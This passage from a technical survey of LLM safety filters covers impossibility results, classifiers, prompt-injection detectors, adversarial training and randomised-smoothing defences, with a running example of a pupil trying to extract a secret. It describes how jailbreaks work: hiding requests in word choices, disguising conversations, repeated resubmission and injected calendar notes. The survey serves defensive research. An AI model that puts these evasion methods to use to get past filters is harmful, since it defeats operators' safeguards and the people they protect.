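- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

A filter that passes nearly all of G's harmless prompts must therefore also pass nearly all of the harmful ones. This applies to learned filters as much as to fixed rules, even if the developer can query M′ any number of times while training the filter.

The proof depends on a cryptographic assumption, namely that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a long time to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver has to compute

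r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after dividing by n. Here n is the product of two large primes, p and q, which only the maker knows. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to start with r and square it t times, keeping the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The maker can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which leaves a much shorter calculation.

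With n = 5 × 11 = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, keeps the remainder of 24, and computes 2²⁴ mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut saves little work in this small example, but if t is a billion and the primes have hundreds of digits, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications while the solver needs a billion.

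G′ uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in four steps:

1. Make a puzzle, and turn its solution into a key.
2. Encrypt the harmful request with the key.
3. Combine the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
4. Run the harmless program G, but use these bits wherever G would have made a random choice.

Suppose Maya writes to the assistant about her homework, and at many points she could use either of two equally natural wordings, such as "can you" or "could you". Each choice can carry one bit. If she chooses the wordings to match the hidden bits, her message is still an ordinary one about homework, and no one can tell that her choices weren't random without solving the puzzle.

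M′ identifies the choices that produced the text, recovers the bits, spends a long time solving the puzzle, decrypts the request, and answers it. A filter that has to decide much sooner can't finish the puzzle, and under the assumption it can't extract any useful information from the text in the time it has.

Ball and colleagues admit that the behavior of M′ is contrived. They built it for the proof, and no ordinary language model searches the wording of homework questions for encrypted instructions. But they argue that other weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have later led to real attacks, and cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that an attacker used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

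From this they conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but the theorem supports a narrower conclusion. It rules out a general method for building fast input filters that would work for every possible model, but a filter for one particular model might still work well. It also doesn't apply to a filter that runs for as long as the model, or to a check that uses the model's internal states. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. This is a fair objection if the operator distrusts the model itself, but an operator who mainly distrusts the users may have good reason to run a second copy of the same model as a check.

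Paraphrasing Maya's message would scramble the hidden bits, so the theorem may not apply to filters that rewrite prompts. Ball and colleagues show separately that these filters also fail if information can be hidden in a way that survives their edits. Nobody has proved that this is possible when the paraphrasing is thorough.

Their theorem about output filters needs the stronger condition that the harm in an answer is itself very hard to recognise. They point out that when harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. The time and room of Maya's party are easy to spot in an answer, but the harm in one of their examples, a long business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect, may be harder to spot.

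G′ constructs its prompts deliberately and doesn't need to search, so none of this directly describes random variation. But *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) shows that the difference in computing power between filters and models is also a practical weakness in commercial systems.

### Where fixed rules work well

Many attackers don't adapt to the filter, and fixed rules can stop them with very little computation. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes detecting encoded text by measuring the average number of characters per token. Tokenisers have long tokens for common words but split encoded text into short pieces. In the paper's example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in English, or 4.8 characters per token. When a cipher shifts every letter by three places, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per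 token.

A rule based on the number of characters per token separated encoded from plain text with over 99% accuracy in a test that applied five encodings, including reversed text and numbers in place of letters, to about 20,000 English prompts. The threshold was between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser. Perplexity alone separated the texts poorly. The count takes almost no extra computation, because the system has to tokenise the message anyway. It works even on texts of about three tokens, so a sliding window can find a short encoded passage in a longer message.

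The rule wrongly flags much Chinese and Arabic text unless the operator adds a second tokeniser to identify such text. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test random capitals, reordered inner letters or attackers who adapt to the rule. A message with only a few altered words might well stay above the threshold. When attacks are rare, a rule with 99% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and the rule flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each attack. The rule is therefore better suited to choosing messages for a slower check than to rejecting them outright.

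Fixed rules are also predictable. The same text always gets the same decision, even if it includes an argument for an exception. The school can tell the history pupil exactly which word caused the block. With a learned filter, staff may be unable to explain why one message scored 0.49 and another 0.51.

Fixed rules work best when the operator knows exactly what the model must not reveal. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences for models that hold secrets, and every defence eventually failed except a fixed rule that searched each answer for the secret values. That rule let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. It checks answers for a short list of secrets, so it doesn't have to anticipate the endless ways an attacker can phrase a request.

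The school could use such a rule to block any answer that contains "15:00" or "Room 12". This would stop many of Maya's attempts, however she spells her question, but it would miss answers that say "three in the afternoon" or "the room next to the library". An exact match protects a random password much better, because there are few other ways to write it. Instructions for making a weapon can be worded in as many ways as the requests for them, so the operator needs a filter that classifies those answers by their meaning.

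## Learned filters under attacks that adapt to them

A filter that classifies texts by their meaning has to learn from examples. This lets it block wordings that its developers never thought of, but it also makes unexpected mistakes, which an attacker who adapts to the filter can search for.

### Training on examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains learned filters, which it calls classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that set out what the filter should block and what it should let through. If the school used this method, it would go roughly as follows:

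1. Staff write the rules. The assistant must not reveal the time, place or guests of the party, but it may discuss political parties and cake recipes.
2. A language model without refusal training writes thousands of messages and answers for each rule.
3. A program makes variants of these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known disguises, alone and in combination. Every variant keeps the label of its original.
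4. A language model that has read descriptions of known attacks writes new ones.
5. The developers train another language model to predict the labels, adding a pool of ordinary messages to keep false positives down.

Training on variants of the same question gives the filter much of its ability to block questions that aren't on a list. If a question appears in English, in French and with scrambled letters, always labeled "harmful", the filter can best predict the label from the meaning the versions share. Because the filter also starts out as a general language model, it may block the question in Spanish even if the training data contained no Spanish.

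Sharma and colleagues tested the filters with 5,681 attack prompts, built with techniques they had kept out of the training variants. With the filters in place, the system refused more than 95% of these prompts, while the target model alone refused 14%. Detection improved when they used a larger model as the filter, more training data or more kinds of variants.

The output filter has an additional difficulty. Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as this estimate exceeds the threshold. For an answer with tokens t₁, …, t_T, training minimises

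λ·L_next + Σ L_label(y, P(harmful | t₁, …, t_k))

where the sum runs over every position k from 1 to T. The label y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and L_label is large when the estimate is far from the label. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the filter from drifting too far from an ordinary language model, and λ sets its weight.

### Why errors remain close by

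Training reduces the share of variants that a filter gets wrong, but rarely to zero. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed, for models that recognise objects in pictures, that even a small share of errors among random variants implies an error much closer to the original. Researchers had long known that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make such a model misclassify it, which surprised many of them because the models were otherwise so accurate.

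The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as the school's point system does. A picture is a point with n coordinates, one for each brightness value. Random noise changes each coordinate by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane, and if the noise carries the picture across it with probability μ, the distance from the original picture to the plane is

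d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

The number of coordinates, n, doesn't appear in this formula because only movement towards the plane matters, and the noise moves the picture by about σ in any one direction. Across all n directions, the noise moves the picture a total distance of about σ√n. The small pictures in one standard collection have 3,072 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves each one by about 5.54. The nearest error is only 0.23 away, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs to move the picture less than a twentieth as far.

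Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the distances they measured were mostly close to the formula's predictions. For one picture of a panda, noise that moved the picture a distance of about 31 made the model classify it as a miniature poodle once in a thousand tries. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a gradient search found one at 0.189.

A theorem about normally distributed noise gives a related result for any model, linear or not. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy versions of a picture, then at least half of those noisy versions are within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To double that distance from its value at a 1% error rate, a developer would have to reduce the error rate to about 1.6 in a million.

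Not all of this carries over to text. An attacker can't change a word by a hundredth. Ford and colleagues also assume that noise never changes the correct label, which is reasonable for faint noise in a picture but often false when someone replaces words. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the closest counterpart, a result about strings of n yes-or-no choices, with all strings equally likely. If a classifier gets 1% of the strings wrong and n is large, an attacker can turn half of all strings into ones it gets wrong by changing at most about 1.17√n choices in each.

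The figure comes from the worst arrangement for the attacker, with all the errors bunched together, for example in the strings with the most yeses. The number of yeses has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the top 1% of strings begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average. A typical string is therefore about 1.16√n changes away from an error.

Suppose Maya's message has 100 places where she can choose between two wordings with the same meaning. If the filter passes 1% of all versions, at least half the versions are within about 12 changes of one that passes. If the school improves the filter until it passes only one version in a million, this distance doubles to about 24 changes. With random variation, Maya would then need about 693,000 messages for an even chance of getting one through, far too many to type by hand. A guided search would have only twice as far to go, provided the feedback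 shows which changes help.

This proviso matters because the theorem shows that a passing version exists nearby but not how to find it. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 places out of 100. Real sentences also aren't strings of independent choices, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that their bounds don't cover natural data. In an attack on a language model, the nearby version must also get an answer from the target model. For text, then, the argument gives good reason to expect errors near a blocked message, but an operator can't use it to work out how near they are.

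### Four detectors against a search

Nasr and colleagues looked for such errors in twelve published defences. Three give the target model special instructions, three train it on known attacks, four are separate learned filters, and two rely on information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. For each defence, they chose attacks based on gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human testing. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against circuit breaking, which had limited Best-of-N to 52% of requests on a Llama model.

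The four filters, usually called detectors, look for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an assistant reads for someone else. Maya might put a request for the guest list in a note on the shared calendar, hoping the assistant will send her the list when a teacher next asks about Friday. Nasr and colleagues used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that handle email, calendars and similar tools.

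Their evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries for each combination. A separate language model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the search also received the detector's confidence score and verdict. The table gives the success rates on two target models and the share of ordinary tasks the assistant still completed with each detector in place.

| Detector | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
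|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would resist as well if its operator tuned it to an acceptable rate of false positives. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one, so a detector made the attack at most about three and a half times as long. The choice of target model mattered as much as the choice of detector. On GPT-5 Mini, attacks succeeded more often with Protect AI than with no detector, but this difference probably means little, because results varied a good deal between runs and the researchers had to leave out some of the attacker's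 goals for this detector.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. It could see the detector's score, which few operators would show an outsider. Three of the detectors are small models based on BERT, much less capable than the models they protect; Google hasn't published the design of Model Armor. Prompt injection is also particularly hard for a filter to recognise, because an instruction to send an email is harmful only if the wrong person wrote it, and many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes. The success rates therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for filters that block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, which are harmful whoever writes them.

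The detectors would have failed even if their scores had been hidden. The human testers, competing for $20,000 in prizes, found hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors without knowing which defences were in place, or whether there were any.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a single run of the search with a crowd of up to 500 people. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A program can already do about as well as a strong individual, but a large group of people still finds weaknesses that it misses.

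The competition also shows that one can learn little from the share of submissions that succeed. On five of six target models, this share was higher with PromptGuard than without. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 23.8% with the detector and 9.3% without. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference presumably reflects who took part in each challenge and how much practice they'd had.

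Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful but limited. An operator can add one without changing the target model, and it will stop some unsophisticated attacks. But the team's own attacks still succeeded against several filters combined.

### Filters built to withstand search

Unlike these detectors, Anthropic's filters are fairly large language models and cover a narrow range of content, mainly information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few users have a legitimate reason to ask for such information, so the operator can set strict thresholds without turning away many people.

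The developers also aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer, because someone without expert knowledge would need reliable help with many separate steps to make a weapon. A jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next is much less useful to such a person.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype in a competition that offered up to $15,000 for a single method of getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None found a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for ordinary use.

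Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the competition's prompts to measure what each layer contributed. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% is low partly because some participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, and so got nothing useful from any version of the model.

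A later version was much more practical. It increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, more noticeably for chemistry questions, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. This version refused the 95% of unfamiliar attacks mentioned above, but those attacks were a fixed set that nobody adapted in response to the filter's decisions.

People adapted their attacks in a public demonstration in February 2025. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood the attacks for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak.

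The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without expert knowledge might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout, while in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. But a real attacker might have far more than a week.

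### The successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that needs less compute and is harder to attack. They found that attackers could exploit separate input and output filters because each examined only half of the exchange. Disguising a conversation to exploit this gap also made the target model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another.

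They first replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and the answer together. Suppose Maya gets the assistant to call the party her dentist appointment. An answer that gives the time of the appointment looks harmless on its own, but a filter that also reads Maya's message can detect that the appointment is the party. The combined filter used 50% more computation than the original pair.

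Cunningham and colleagues then arranged the filters in two stages. A small filter checks every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. If the small filter flags a harmless exchange, the result is usually extra computation, not a refusal, so the operator can set it to flag exchanges that seem only slightly suspicious. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

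In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small filter. While the target model writes, it computes thousands of internal values for each token, and the probe simply forms a weighted sum of them:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of internal values at token t, and W and b are numbers learned in training. A high z_t means the exchange is probably harmful. Because the target model already computes ψ_t, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

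Each of the probe's training labels applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If the training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average z_t over 16 consecutive tokens and weight the penalty at each position in proportion to e^z̄, where z̄ is that average. Positions that look harmless then count for very little, while a confident false alarm counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single one can stop an answer.

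When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in a larger filter and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_filter

The combination works better than either part alone because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on recorded attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate filters of different sizes. Anthropic also argues that attackers have more difficulty manipulating a model's internal values than its final answer. The recorded attacks can't confirm this because the attackers weren't trying to fool a probe. The evidence has to come from people who attacked the finished system.

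For each version, testers tried to find an attack that got the model to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
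| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and well established. The final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the target model. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with new thresholds, it refused only 0.073%. The drop from that figure is about a third.

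The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it appears in the table, because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The target model, the questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests.

Other details do favour the newer design. Testers found four attacks that got the first system to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. They found none that did so on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They had found none on the two-stage system either, but experts outside the reward programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so someone could still find one that works on the final system.

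In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had got past two deployed classifiers, one of them Anthropic's, while plain random variation had failed. AISI advised developers to also monitor traffic across many attempts.

Anthropic has since extended this approach to cyberattacks. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a new set of classifiers that detect likely misuse and stop the model from responding. It wanted broad coverage because criminals could make money from such a capable model. That month a researcher claimed to have bypassed the classifiers. As Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. This was the company's own assessment, and outsiders can't easily settle such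 disputes when neither side can safely publish the answers.

### The cost of training against attacks

A developer who discovers a successful attack can add it to the filter's training data. Adversarial training does this systematically, and Howe and colleagues measured how well it protects a classifier. In each round, they attacked the current version of the classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary texts. They then attacked the new version. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%.

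Attacking the latest version in every round is essential. According to Nasr and colleagues, the three defences that trained the target model on known attacks failed because those attacks were fixed in advance. A model can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks without becoming much harder to attack in other ways.

Random changes are a poor substitute for real attacks in this training. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with random tokens added, a gradient search still succeeded on most texts. Its success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on larger ones. Ford and colleagues found that even resistance to random noise is hard to learn. One of their models, trained on noisy pictures, classified 99.9% of them correctly but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same amount of noise.

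Protection also depends on how closely a new attack resembles those in training. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against a gradient search that added text at the end of a message. The training also protected them against a weaker method that added text in the same place. When the gradient search put its text slightly before the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones lost more. When it put the text at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Even against a larger filter, then, an attacker can look for a kind of change that the training left out.

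To compare costs, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training on a spam-filtering task. The relationship was roughly

attack cost ≈ k·(training cost)^s

with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the training budget to double the attacker's costs. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every size tested, up to about 12 billion parameters, and the advantage was greater when the attack differed from those used in training.

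The trend across model sizes was more encouraging for defenders. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of protection, although they needed more computation in total because each round took so much more. Attacking them also took more computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

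Part of this effect may not help the operator of an online filter. Howe and colleagues' attackers ran the model themselves, so a larger model increased the computation they needed. When someone sends messages to a company's filter, the company supplies much of that computation. The defender still has an advantage, because adversarial training is done once and protects against every later message, while these attackers had to start again for each text. That advantage shrinks if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because the computation used to find it is then spread over every request it works on.

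## Random perturbation used as a defence

Attackers alter a request at random in the hope that one version gets through, but operators can also use random variation as a defence. They can make randomly altered copies of each incoming message and block the message if most of the copies look harmful.

### From noisy pictures to altered text

The idea comes from models that recognise pictures. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that this vote resists every sufficiently small change to the picture. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change smaller than

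R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the outcome. Such a proof is called a certificate. It covers all changes within the stated distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it assumes nothing about how the model works. With two classes and a p_A of 99%, R is 2.33σ. Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same number as the distance to the nearest error of a linear model that gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong. For a smoothed model, no error can be closer than that.

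Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the operator must estimate it. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), the original method uses 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the classifier doesn't clearly favour one class across the copies, the system abstains. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the certified distance is only about 3.8σ.

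Text has no brightness values to add noise to. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, altered characters instead. Their method treats each message as follows:

1. Make n copies and randomly alter a few per cent of the characters in each, by replacing scattered characters, inserting new ones or overwriting one continuous stretch.
2. Have the target model answer every copy.
3. Check which answers are harmful, and take a vote.
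4. Return one of the answers from the winning side.

The target model needs no extra training, and the operator doesn't have to know which part of a message is the attack.

### Which attacks fall apart

Gradient search produces strings that depend on an exact sequence of tokens. Such a string is like the isolated point in Solis and Wets's proof, which random search will practically never find and random changes will practically always move away from. Robey and colleagues took strings that had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to a Llama 2 model. For some kinds of change, altering a tenth of a string's characters brought the success rate below 1%.

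Suppose Maya has found a 20-character string that makes the assistant reveal the time of her party, but only if every character is correct. If the school makes ten copies and alters each character with a probability of 10%, each copy has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of keeping the string intact. The string would survive in a majority of the copies in only about one vote in 2,300.

A request in ordinary language still means the same with a few wrong letters, so a model that would have answered the original will probably answer most of the altered copies too. The same applies to a role-play story several paragraphs long. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request in fluent English. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

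Best-of-N probably lies in between. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful variants again unchanged, most failed more often than they worked. In a majority vote over ten copies, a variant that works a quarter of the time would win about 2% of the time, and less often if the defence's alterations weakened it further.

### The vote

Let r be the probability that the check flags one altered copy, and suppose the system blocks a message if it flags at least m of n copies. If the copies are independent, the probability of a block is

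Σ C(n, j)·rʲ·(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. Suppose the school makes ten copies of each message and blocks it if at least six are flagged. For a message of Maya's with r = 0.8, a single check would let it through 20% of the time, but the vote does so only 3.3% of the time.

| Probability that one copy is flagged | Passes a single check | Passes the vote | Passes at least one of 100 votes |
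|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 3.3% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | over 99.99% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 83% | over 99.99% |

Voting makes the check's usual decision on a message more likely. This helps an attacker whose message still passes after most alterations, as the last row shows, but it also helps harmless users. If the check wrongly flags 10% of the copies of a question about political parties, the vote blocks that question about once in 7,000 times.

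The last column assumes that the school draws new random changes every time Maya sends a message. She can then repeat the same message until it gets through, and with r = 0.8 she has an even chance of succeeding within 21 attempts. Stricter rules would delay her success. SmoothLLM also blocks a message when the vote is tied, which would reduce her chance to 0.6% per vote and 47% over 100 votes. Using 20 copies and a threshold of 11 would reduce it to 0.26% per vote and 23% over 100 votes, but would take twice as much computation.

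### Fixing the random draw

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this weakness the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. They compared standard randomised smoothing of images with a version that used the same noise every time. Resubmitting the same image didn't help an attacker against the fixed version, but it worked increasingly well against the random one, even when the defence took a vote over 100 noisy copies each time.

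Fixing the noise usually reduced protection only slightly. Against a gradient attack, smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as smoothing with random noise once it used about five copies or more, so Lucas and colleagues attribute the protection to averaging over copies, not to unpredictability. Fixing the noise did weaken another defence, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model. This defence classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly with random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between three patterns restored the original performance.

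The school could compute its random changes from the message and a secret key, so the same message always produced the same ten copies. If Maya's message lost the first vote, it would lose every later one.

But Maya can add a full stop, and the altered message gets a new draw. If 100 slightly different versions each have a 3.3% chance, her chance of getting at least one through is back to 96%. Fixing the draw does nothing against random variation, because an attacker using Best-of-N already sends a new variant each time. It also makes a successful variant more useful, because that variant passes every time and Maya can share it with her friends. With fresh randomness, she might need another 20 or so attempts to get the same message through again.

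The school could remove differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation before computing the draw, but rewording would still change it. Using one fixed pattern of changes for all messages would avoid new draws, but it would also make the filter deterministic, and Maya could search for a message that gets past the filter under that pattern. Fresh randomness has the advantage of making scores noisy, which can slow down a guided search. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this benefit against some query-based attacks.

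### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, a defence that uses neither random changes nor a majority vote. Suppose the school has a learned filter that blocks "When is my surprise party?", and Maya gets past it by adding innocent words at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole message, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the message if the filter flags any version. If Maya added no more than d tokens, one of the versions is her original question, which the filter blocks.

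For a harmful request P and any addition a of up to d tokens, this gives

E[erase-and-check blocks P + a] ≥ E[filter blocks P]

where both sides are averages over the same set of harmful requests. In other words, additions within the limit can't reduce the share of harmful requests that the system blocks to less than the filter's own share without any additions. This held for 92% of 520 AdvBench requests when Kumar and colleagues used a Llama 2 model as the filter, and for all of 120 test requests when they used DistilBERT, a small model that they had trained for the purpose. The method of attack makes no difference, so nobody has to run one to calculate these figures.

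The certificate assumes that the filter recognises the original request and that the attacker only adds text. It doesn't cover a paraphrase, a translation or the scrambled letters of Best-of-N, because removing tokens from such a message doesn't restore the original. If the filter answers partly at random, as the Llama 2 version does, the certificate guarantees only the probability of a block on each submission, so Maya can resubmit her question in the hope that the filter misses it.

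More checks are needed when the added tokens may not be at the end of the prompt. For a message of 30 tokens, removing up to 20 from the end requires 20 extra checks. Removing one continuous stretch of up to 20 tokens from anywhere requires 410 checks, and removing any combination of up to six tokens requires about 768,000. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on short prompts, checking a prompt with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Checking a random 30% of the versions with tokens removed from the end caught more than 90% of gradient-search attacks, but this faster method provides no certificate.

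Every additional version also adds a chance of a false positive. If a pupil asks "Is there a party for me to vote for?", removing the last three words leaves "Is there a party for me", which the school's filter may well block. Kumar and colleagues reduced such errors by training DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts, and it accepted 98% of the harmless test prompts. Those test prompts were plain questions about topics such as solar energy, so they were unlikely to look harmful when shortened.

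The certificate is so strong because the defence blocks a prompt if even one shortened version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues calculated that if a majority of the same versions had to be flagged, the certificate could cover additions of at most d/2 tokens, and often fewer.

### What the guarantees for voting assume

SmoothLLM also has a guarantee, but it depends on how the attack behaves. Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string keeps working while fewer than k of its characters change and always fails once k or more do. Then r is the probability that the random changes alter at least k of the string's characters, and the vote formula gives the probability that SmoothLLM blocks the attack. The guarantee doesn't apply to a message that still works after heavy alteration.

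Even strings from gradient search don't fully satisfy it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often such strings still worked on a Llama 2 model after random replacements. The success rate after k changes was roughly

0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which falls quickly but never reaches zero. They therefore assume only that at most a share ε of the altered copies succeed once k or more characters have changed. According to the formula, six changes are enough for ε = 5%.

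In their example, a 240-character message contains a 100-character attack string, and the defence alters 24 characters. At least six of the changes fall within the string 98% of the time, so r is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. With ten copies, an attack would win the vote about once in 50,000 attempts.

This is too optimistic if some strings are more fragile than others. The measured curve averages over many strings, so 5% could mean that every string survives in 5% of copies, or that one string in 20 survives in nearly all of them. Such a string would win almost every vote, and an attacker would have to produce only about 20 strings to find one. The constant 0.013 in the formula may come from such strings, or from judge error. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't see the random draws or adapt to them, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

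Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a condition that applies to any vote of this kind. The vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

r ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

For ten copies and a success rate of 99%, the bound requires an r of at least 0.98. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact formula gives 99.4% at an r of 0.8 if ties count as blocks. The larger problem is that r depends on the attack. An operator can measure it for known attacks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a similar r for the next one.

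Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, tried to avoid assumptions about the attack by hiding tokens. Each copy shows the model a random k of the message's n tokens. If the attacker has changed R tokens, the probability that a copy contains none of them is

ρ = C(n − R, k) / C(n, k)

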